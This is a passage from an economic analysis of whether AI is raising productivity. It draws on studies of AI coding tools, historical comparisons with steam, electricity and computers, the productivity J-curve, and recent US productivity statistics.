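Studies differ on whether gains grow because the models improve or because people learn to use them. Demirer and colleagues found that, among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits stayed fairly flat for months and then rose sharply when a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as each developer used AI more, with no clear extra gain for users after new models appeared. Their test was weak, though, because few developers still worked without AI by then, and it could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. If practice matters most, firms that start now will need time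 to catch up even with excellent models.

The forecasts should use the saving that remains after subtracting checking, failed attempts and the price of the tool. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. For a developer who costs $15,000 a month, $856 reduces the saving by almost 6 percentage points.

A forecaster who uses the small rise in software releases as the saving on code writing alone would count the slow stages twice, because the formula already counts tasks that AI does not speed up as saving nothing. Suppose a developer spends a quarter of her time writing code and AI cuts that time by 80 percent. Each project then takes 20 percent less time, so she can complete 25 percent more projects. A rise of 20 to 30 percent in releases is therefore compatible with a very large saving on code writing.

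Acemoglu's 27 percent saving now looks too low for the programming that people choose to give to AI. For other work, there is much less new evidence, and it does not support applying Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent saving to 60 percent of all tasks. But even the small savings in Denmark would matter if they became output. If a third of all workers saved 3 percent of their time, the total saving would be 1 percent of all labour. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's labour share gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.5 percent, which is most of what he expects over ten years. The Danish savings also came from chatbots that are already out of date.

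## What do steam, electricity and computers suggest about the size and timing of the gains?

Studies of workers and firms cover only the first few years of AI, and some earlier inventions took decades to raise productivity. Many economists therefore compare AI with steam, electricity and computers. They call all four general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995 as technologies that spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

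AI easily meets the criterion of improvement, since the length of the software tasks that models can complete grew about twelvefold within a year. It is widely used, but not yet intensively. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. ChatGPT came out the next year, but the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 still used AI for only 1.5 hours a week. AI has also led to further inventions, such as the coding agents and customer service assistants that companies have built on language models. But the most important invention to follow from electricity was a new kind of factory, and AI has no obvious equivalent yet.

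Meeting the criteria does not tell us how large the gains will be. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that one list of general purpose technologies includes the waterwheel, the railway, mass production, lasers and the internet, and worry that history is too short for so many separate revolutions.

### Steam

Steam power added very little to growth at first because the industry was so small. Using figures that draw on the work of the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) show in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that steam added 0.01 percentage points (pp) a year to growth in the whole economy between 1760 and 1800. Productivity gains in the steam industry contributed 0.006 pp, because productivity rose by 3 percent a year but the industry's output equalled only 0.2 percent of GDP.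 Other firms' use of steam engines contributed about 0.004 pp, because steam capital grew by 4 percent a year but earned only 0.1 percent of national income.

Between 1830 and 1860, as railways spread, steam's contribution rose to 0.29 percentage points a year. That is still less than half of the 0.67 percentage points that computers, software and communications equipment added to US labour productivity growth between 1973 and 1995, when many economists could see no effect from computers.

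### Electricity

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared electricity with computers in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

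The main reason was the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central line shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners built their factories on several floors around the engine and grouped similar machines along the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. To change one department, they had to stop the whole plant.

At first, electricity changed little of this, because owners could replace the steam engine with an electric motor and keep the shaft. Many then adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came only with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity reduced the energy needed to run machinery, but that the gain in output from the same capital and labour was more important.

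With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials through the plant faster. They could build single-storey factories with lighter walls, which no longer had to support overhead shafts. They could also rewire one section while the rest kept running.

But an old factory that still worked was rarely worth replacing. Electricity was also expensive for a long time. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, and by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many entrepreneurs chose steam until about 1910.

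Electric motors supplied less than 0.5 percent of the mechanical power in US manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year in the three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

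David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of its potential users have adopted it. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the number of firms switching each year peaks at the halfway point. Average costs keep falling after that, so the saving from each additional firm is a larger share of the average cost. For a technology that saves 30 percent of costs, productivity growth peaks when about 54 percent of firms have adopted it.

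Electricity was only one cause of the surge. More than a million Europeans a year migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that higher wages led employers to hire more selectively and keep workers longer, just as the new factories made reliable staff more valuable. They attribute the surge to both changes together, so its full size overstates the effect of electricity alone.

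### Computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox. US TFP growth had fallen from about 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989, even though firms were spending heavily on computers.

David thought Solow had looked for the gains from computers too early. Computers made up only 0.56 percent of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990, measured by the services they provided. David reckoned that computers had spread through the American economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through its factories by the start of the century. He expected a strong recovery in productivity growth but did not think it was guaranteed.

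The recovery had already begun when he wrote this in 2000, but it did not last. US TFP grew by 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then by only 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. Aghion and Bunel list several possible reasons. Official statistics may have missed some of the later gains, or digital inventions may have improved entertainment more than production. They also cite research on how Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft at first raised productivity but then grew so dominant that they discouraged new competitors.

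### Turning past booms into a forecast

As well as using Acemoglu's formula, Aghion and Bunel made a forecast directly from history. They compared labour productivity growth before, during and after two technological waves:

| Wave | Before | During | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 pp |
| Computers in the US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 pp |

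If AI has as large an effect as the two earlier waves, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Twelve years of this extra growth would leave productivity 10 to 16 percent higher than it would otherwise be. After both earlier waves, productivity growth fell below its old rate.

This forecast roughly agrees with Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate of about 1.0 percentage points for labour productivity. But the agreement is weak support for the forecast, because both methods allow a wide range of assumptions. The historical method attributes the whole rise in growth to a single technology. In Europe, some of the growth in the 1920s was recovery from the First World War, and leaving out 1914 to 1920, as they do, does not remove all of it.

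The timing is even less certain. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. They count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning (software that learns from data) became prominent, so they expect gains from the mid-2020s. But counting from the first major AI conference in 1956 would put the start of the boom in 1986, and counting from 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared, would put it in 2047.

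David himself warned against such forecasts. He thought the electricity case showed why people should not give up on computers too early, but that it could not be used to predict whether or when a boom would come.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. A firm that adopts a new technology has to train staff, redesign its work and collect data, and official statistics miss much of this intangible investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises faster than actual productivity.

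Suppose an economy's workers and equipment produce 100 units a year. In year 1, the economy shifts 5 percent of them from serving customers to reorganising work around AI, which reduces output by 5 units. In year 2, everyone returns to normal production, and the new organisation adds 5.5 units, enough to repay the 5 units with a normal return of 10 percent. For simplicity, the benefit lasts only one year.

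| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 95 | 105.5 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Labour and equipment used | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uncounted input from the new organisation | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 95 | 105.5 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 5 percent and then rises by 11 percent, but true TFP stays the same. In year 1, statisticians miss part of the output. In year 2, they miss one of the inputs, so labour and equipment seem to have become more productive. If the new organisation yielded 8.5 units instead of 5.5, the extra 3 would be a true gain. A rebound in measured TFP therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has made the economy more productive.

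When firms invest every year, the error depends on whether investment is growing faster than the stock of capital it adds to:

understatement of TFP growth = uncounted investment per counted dollar × counted investment as a share of GDP × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

For example, suppose software investment is 2 percent of GDP, each dollar of it comes with $9 of uncounted investment, and software investment grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the software capital stock. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the uncounted investment is. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no J-curve for research and development, where investment has been steady for decades.

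They estimate the uncounted part from share prices. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of stock market value, and they attribute most of the difference to training, new processes and other hidden assets. But investors may also pay more for a company because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic, in which case the hidden assets are smaller than the share price implies.

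Using this approach, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. But uncounted investment does not explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the paper's 2018 pre-publication version, official TFP growth was 1.2 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. Corrected growth fell more, by 1.7 points, because the error was already large during the boom.

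### How could we tell that there is no J-curve?

Anyone can explain away weak productivity figures by pointing to uncounted investment, so that explanation needs tests it could fail. The clearest test comes from the formula, which implies that the understatement should end once AI investment stops growing faster than the stock of AI capital. As investment slows further, measured productivity growth should exceed true growth. If investment levelled off for several years and productivity still did not pick up, firms would most likely have wasted much of the money.

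Another test is whether investment in AI creates substantial intangible assets, such as trained staff and new processes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology does not count as general-purpose if investment in it fails to create them. If AI is general-purpose, companies that invest heavily in it should have more of these assets, and a higher market value than their recorded assets explain.

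Early adopters should also recover before others do. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first in firms that used industrial AI, but early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. Because that average covers only the firms that got through, it overstates the prospects of a firm that is just starting. The data also predate the spread of generative AI.

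McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought robots and cut staff. These manufacturers actually lost output, whereas the missing output in year 1 of the worked example was produced but not counted. Both explanations predict a dip before a rise, but if most of the dip is a real loss, AI has so far reduced output by more than the J-curve calculation implies.

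### An estimate based on software and other intangibles

Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, is one of the economists behind the steam figures above. In the same paper, Bontadini and colleagues estimate AI's long-run effect from investment rather than from tasks. They divide the economy into a part that produces commercial knowledge, such as software, research, designs and marketing, and a part that uses this knowledge to produce everything else. AI raises productivity in the production of knowledge, which then becomes cheaper, so the rest of the economy uses more of it. In their model, the long-run gain in labour productivity growth is

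(knowledge production's share of GDP + intangible capital's share of income ÷ labour share) × productivity lead

The productivity lead is how many percentage points faster TFP grows in knowledge production than in the rest of the economy. Suppose knowledge production is 12 percent of GDP, intangible capital earns 12 percent of income and the labour share is 60 percent. The bracket is then 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, and a lead of 3 percentage points a year adds almost 1 percentage point to growth.

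Bontadini and colleagues' central estimates of the gain are up to 1 percentage point a year for the United States and about 0.3 percentage points for Europe. Europe's software industry is smaller, but the larger difference is that its productivity and use of software capital grew more slowly between 2010 and 2019.

The US figure is close to Aghion and Bunel's, even though it comes from quite different data. But the projections rely on recent trends in software and other intangible investment, much of which has little to do with AI. The gain also lasts only as long as productivity keeps growing faster in knowledge production than in the rest of the economy.

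### The sceptical reading

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks computers gave productivity only a temporary lift. In his account, electricity, running water and the combustion engine changed almost every part of life, while computers mainly changed information, communication and entertainment. Offices could make the switch from paper files and typewriters to databases and the internet only once, and most of the productivity gain from it was over by about 2004.

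The record since then supports him on computers. The surge in US manufacturing in the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer boom lasted about a decade. It is less clear whether AI will follow the same pattern as computers, because office software still needed a person to write the report or answer the customer, and AI can now do some of that work.

Jones points out that past technologies also left long-run growth at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and suggests that the economy may have needed all the inventions of the past 150 years just to keep growing at 2 percent. In that case, forecasters should not simply add AI's contribution to ordinary growth, which already includes the contributions of earlier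 technologies. AI might only replace those contributions as they fade.

Steam, electricity and computers are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having succeeded. In the 1950s, nuclear power seemed likely to transform the economy too, with electricity "too cheap to meter", but forecasters rarely use it as a model for AI. A fair comparison would include every technology that once looked as promising as AI does now. Aghion and Bunel are selective about countries as well. They use the United States as their example for computers, but in Britain, where firms also bought computers, productivity growth did not speed up in the late 1990s.

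### Why AI might be faster

Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI will raise productivity sooner than steam did because it starts in a much larger part of the economy. Steam-engine production took about 100 years to reach 4 percent of GDP. Software production is already at about that level in some economies, and production of all commercial knowledge is at 10 to 15 percent. The same improvement in productivity has a much larger effect on the economy from the start.

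AI also needs less new equipment than electrification did. A factory owner who wanted separate motors often had to replace a building that would have lasted for decades, while an office can use a language model on the computers it already has. Unlike electric motors, AI can also do some of the work of adopting it. For example, a coding agent can write the software that connects a company's records to a model.

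David found that computers spread about as fast as the small electric motors that drove individual machines, although people had also said that computers would spread much faster than electricity had. He compared computers with these motors rather than with all electric power. The motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997.

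AI can remove some obstacles to its own adoption more easily than others. Plants in McElheran and colleagues' 2021 data most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as obstacles, followed by a lack of expertise. Cheaper models and coding agents lower costs and reduce the need for experts. Finding a good use is harder, because someone who knows the business has to work out which tasks to change, as factory owners did when they moved their machines away from the drive shaft.

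## Has AI raised measured productivity yet?

US labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but economists disagree about whether AI has contributed.

### The latest figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since 2020. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2 percent, which would compound to 4.9 percent if repeated for four quarters. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same.

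One quarter is weak evidence, partly because statisticians revise the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for the quarter at 3.6 percent, then raised the estimate, mainly because later data showed more output. It also raised its estimate for the whole year from 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4 percent. Averages over several years are more reliable. The table combines the bureau's figures with two that include farms, from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026).

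| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1996 to 2004 (including farms) | 3.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| 2023 to second quarter of 2026 (including farms) | 2.5% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, so it is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. But the new rate is close to the average since 1947 and well below the rate during the computer boom. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

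### The case that AI is already visible

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to revised government figures, which lowered the estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. If output was the same, having 403,000 fewer jobs out of roughly 160 million raises the estimate of output per worker by about 0.25 percent.

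This is good evidence that productivity rose in 2025, but it doesn't show why. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation. He also found none in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point. That half point is a total for the whole period, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. By Furman's figures, productivity is about 4 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate of 1.5 percent a year, and AI accounts for roughly an eighth of the difference.

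Furman expects AI to help raise productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. He thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, most have hardly started, and some are losing productivity because they have hired people to work out what to do with it. But he attributes only a small part of the growth so far to AI.

A larger effect may be visible in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). From 2010 to 2026, it rose by an average of 7.7 percent a year in the sector and 1.2 percent in the whole economy.

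The information sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers but produces roughly 5 percent of GDP, so 6 extra percentage points of growth there would add about 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy, a substantial part of the pickup. But the sector's productivity grew about 6.3 times as fast as the whole economy's in both periods, so its lead has widened only in proportion to faster growth everywhere. Data centres also need a lot of equipment and very few staff, so output per worker can jump when companies build more of them, even if nobody works more efficiently.

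### The case that something else explains the pickup

The timing makes it harder to attribute the faster growth to AI. Chad Syverson, another of the economists behind the J-curve, dates the faster growth from mid-2022 in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). ChatGPT came out that November, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. The pandemic had also led more people to change jobs and start businesses, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Syverson thinks AI could since have taken over as the cause, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

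Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers an alternative explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When demand was slow to recover, they let their workforces shrink relative to output. This raises output per hour without any new technology.

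In aggregate data, Luck finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than from 2013 to 2019, while output grew at nearly the same rate as before. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent to about 5 percent a year, and hours also rose. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009, when firms produced more without hiring.

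These totals can't settle the question, as Luck partly accepts, because firms that used AI to do the same work with fewer people would produce the same pattern. Standard growth accounting treats the same output growth from slower-growing inputs as faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP). His conclusion therefore depends on evidence that the fall in hours was a correction.

He found that evidence by comparing industries. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. He also tried six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of them predicted which industries cut back on labour or where productivity growth sped up.

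His explanation can account for the fast growth in 2023 and 2024, but not for how high productivity is now, unless firms already had too many staff in 2019 or now have too few. Keeping surplus workers lowers productivity at first, and letting them go restores it, so the two effects should cancel out between late 2019 and late 2026. Yet productivity grew by 0.8 pp a year more over that period than in the previous cycle. The Kansas City Fed also finds that productivity has moved further above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, whereas a correction would only have returned it to the trend.

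### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

Other comparisons between industries are less negative than Luck's, but none shows that AI is the main cause of productivity gains. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in the Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in overall productivity growth. Most of the gain came from a few industries. They added up industries' contributions, starting with the most negative, and the running total stayed below zero until they had included about 64 percent of the economy. If a technology raised productivity everywhere, the running total would rise much more smoothly.

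Syverson found that sectors that used more AI in 2025 tended to have increased their contribution to productivity growth by more since 2019, but with so few sectors the link could be due to chance. Retail weakens the link most, because productivity growth there rose sharply even though few shops use AI. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson warns against relying on that result, since leaving out the case that fits worst would strengthen almost any link.

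Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that productivity grows faster in sectors that use a lot of AI, but that it already did before the pandemic (Axios, *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*, 2026). In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen grouped industries by exposure to AI and also found higher growth in the most exposed ones, but the trends had been fairly steady over time.

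Finance, software and professional services adopted AI first, but their productivity had long been growing faster than productivity in construction or hotels. Comparing industries' growth rates picks up that older lead, while comparing changes in growth removes it. This may explain why Çakır Melek and Miller found a link between AI adoption and productivity growth and Luck did not.

Luck's industry data end in 2024, before coding agents became common. He says his result rules out only effects large enough to change the productivity of whole industries by then. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published industry figures for 2025 in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, so economists can now repeat the test with a more useful year of data.

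### Better technology or busier equipment?

If a hotel fills 80 percent of its rooms instead of 70 with the same staff and building, it produces 14 percent more from the same inputs. Its measured TFP therefore rises by 14 percent, even though its methods haven't improved.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed try to remove this effect from US productivity figures using a method that Basu, Fernald and Kimball developed in 2006. Statisticians can observe how many hours each employee works, but not how hard people work or how many hours a day machines run. A firm with more orders usually increases all three together, so the economists use changes in hours per worker to estimate changes in the other two. They then subtract the estimated change in intensity, known as utilisation, from TFP growth. The remainder should be closer to true technological change.

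The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows that ordinary TFP grew by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, the latest it covers, while adjusted TFP fell by 0.42 percent.

| Source of growth, year to second quarter of 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and changes in the workforce | 0.9 pp |
| More intensive use of workers and equipment | 1.5 pp |
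| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 pp |
| Labour productivity | 2.0% |

On these figures, all the growth came from additional capital and from working people and machines harder. Tedeschi reached much the same conclusion, citing longer factory runs, fuller hotels and heavier use of servers and chips that companies had already bought. This kind of growth is real, but it ends once existing capacity is fully used.

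The adjusted fall of 0.42 percent should not be taken literally, though. It would mean that American businesses became worse at turning inputs into output during a year of rapid technical progress. Errors in the data are a more likely explanation. The quarterly rates ranged from plus 2.4 percent to minus 2.2 percent within that year, and technology does not fluctuate that much. Hours per worker are also an uncertain guide to how intensively a company uses a data centre.

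The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the two measures over a longer period. Abdelrahman and Foerster assume that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. They estimate the chance that it was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57 percent based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP.

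The two measures also diverged in the 1990s, with labour productivity growing faster than adjusted TFP from mid-1996. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran the model using only data up to 1997, the results were inconclusive, although we now know that a boom had begun. Weak TFP in 2026 is therefore not proof that no boom is coming, but TFP would also be weak if none were coming.

### AI as spending and AI as productivity

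AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres is itself economic activity. Furman thinks this is still the main way AI affects the US economy.

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre, spending $60 million on imported chips and servers and $40 million on construction and other local work. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract imports because the investment figure includes goods that other countries produced, not because imports make the country poorer.

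Counting AI investment without subtracting imports exaggerates AI's contribution to growth. Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. Each contribution is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, so a category worth 2 percent of GDP that grows by 30 percent adds 0.6 percentage points. They find that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of this contribution in quarters when they rose sharply.

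Even this correction is rough, because the national accounts have no entry for AI. Their figures for software and computers include ordinary office equipment and don't show how many imported computers go to households rather than companies. Soto and colleagues therefore subtract only part of computer imports, based on capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. This probably subtracts too little, since servers go almost entirely to companies. Company accounts are no more precise, because Amazon, the largest spender, also invests in warehouses. Only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear.

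Slok estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. He also sees no AI in the productivity data. The two views are compatible because building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output, so output per hour barely changes unless that work is more productive than average.

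Once the data centre is running, it adds to the capital that people work with. This capital deepening raises labour productivity and may already account for part of the 0.9 pp in the table. TFP rises only if the companies that rent the computers get more out of them than they cost.

### How large an effect should we expect by now?

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 percent of businesses in four countries said they used it. The US Census Bureau, which asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks, puts the share at about a quarter. Small firms, which use AI less, count as much as large ones in the Bureau's headline figure.

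In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in American firms as widespread but shallow, and reports that measured gains are smaller than those executives perceive.

We can use these shares to estimate how much AI could have added to labour productivity in the nearly four years since ChatGPT came out. The first two rows of the table use the 3 percent of working time that Danish chatbot users reported saving. For the third, we assume that newer tools save daily users 10 percent of their time and other AI users 1 percent. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people use all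 the time they save productively, so in the last column we assume that they spend only half of it on additional work.

| Assumption | Working time saved | Effect on growth per year | Effect if half the time goes into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only daily users save 3% | 0.5% | 0.13 pp | 0.06 pp |
| All users save 3% | 1.6% | 0.42 pp | 0.21 pp |
| Daily users save 10%, other users 1% | 2.0% | 0.53 pp | 0.26 pp |

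The second row's estimate is generous, because someone who uses a chatbot a few times a year can't save 3 percent of her time. Furman's half point is about the same as the total in the first row. A reasonable guess from these figures is that AI has added 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year, and more in 2026 than in 2023.

Productivity growth since 2023 has been about 1 percentage point higher than in the 2010s, so AI could explain between a tenth and a third of the increase. Fortune reports that the St. Louis Fed put the total gain since late 2022, from all causes, at 1.9 percent above the earlier trend. An AI effect within this range would also be very hard to detect, because the latest revision to a single quarter changed growth over the year by 0.3 percentage points, as much as AI's contribution at the top of the range.

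### What the statistics miss

GDP misses part of AI's benefit because some AI services are free. A tenant who asks a free chatbot about her lease, instead of paying a lawyer $300, gets the advice and keeps her money. GDP is $300 lower until she spends that money on something else. This uncounted benefit arises at home, so it cannot hide a productivity boom inside companies.

Measuring prices is a more serious problem. Statisticians cannot directly count the output of many services, so they estimate it by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review leases, charges $200 per review instead of $400, and gets twice as many clients. Its revenue is unchanged, so measured output doubles if the price index includes the price cut but stays the same if statisticians miss it.

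Unmeasured quality improvements cause a similar error. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. To the extent that customers are paying more for a better product, counting the increase as inflation understates real output.

Statisticians may also record the gains in the wrong place. If a hospital uses an AI service to schedule operations, the benefit appears in health care, not in the industry that produced the AI. If statisticians measure hospital output badly, the benefit doesn't appear at all. Economists who compare industries by their use of AI may then miss part of its effect.

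Uncounted investment, the mechanism behind the J-curve, could also be hiding some of AI's effect on productivity. Syverson and his co-authors found that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for more than a decade. But to hide half a percentage point of growth every year, this investment would have to rise each year by about half a percent of GDP, or more than $150 billion in the United States. That is possible while companies spend heavily on AI, but adoption is still shallow in most firms, and they seem unlikely to add that much uncounted reorganisation each year.

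All these gaps existed before AI. Search engines and online maps were already free in the 2010s, and statisticians have always struggled to measure the quality of software. The gaps understate current growth relative to past growth only if they are getting wider.

### Results that would favour each side

A recovery in hiring would be the most useful test of Luck's explanation. Firms can shed surplus workers only once, so if those cuts caused the pickup, productivity growth should fall back towards 1.5 percent when hours start to grow again. If AI caused it, productivity growth should stay above 2 percent and output should grow faster, as it did in the late 1990s. So far, hours have hardly changed, rising just 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

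Soto and colleagues suggest watching the gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. The gap would be evidence that AI is raising productivity if it grew wider than it was before the pandemic, preferably in industries beyond information and finance. If it stays the same in the data for 2025 to 2027 while the highly exposed industries use far more AI, it will be hard to argue that AI is driving the national figures.

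Adjusted TFP is the measure closest to what the forecasts predict, but it is so erratic that several years of data are necessary. Aghion and Bunel forecast a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, which would raise TFP by about 2 percent in three years, enough to stand out from most revisions. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year would raise it by 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. Flat TFP through 2029 would count heavily against the higher forecast, unless AI investment was still growing fast enough for a J-curve to explain it. Strong TFP growth that began in the industries using the most AI would count just as heavily against Acemoglu's forecast.

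## Can the tasks that AI does not do hold back growth?

AI's abilities have grown much faster than measured productivity. One possible reason is that most products require many tasks, and the tasks that AI does not speed up, which economists call weak links, limit how much speeding up the others can raise output.

### From O-rings to weak links

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer multiplied together the quality of the work at each step of production, so one bad step spoils good work on all the others. The theory is named after the rubber seals between parts of the space shuttle Challenger's rockets, which became brittle in record cold and leaked, causing the shuttle to explode after launch in 1986. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products work. If one step goes right only half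 the time, 46 percent work, and perfecting the other nine steps raises this only to 50 percent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied a similar idea to AI. They drew on the Baumol effect to suggest that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

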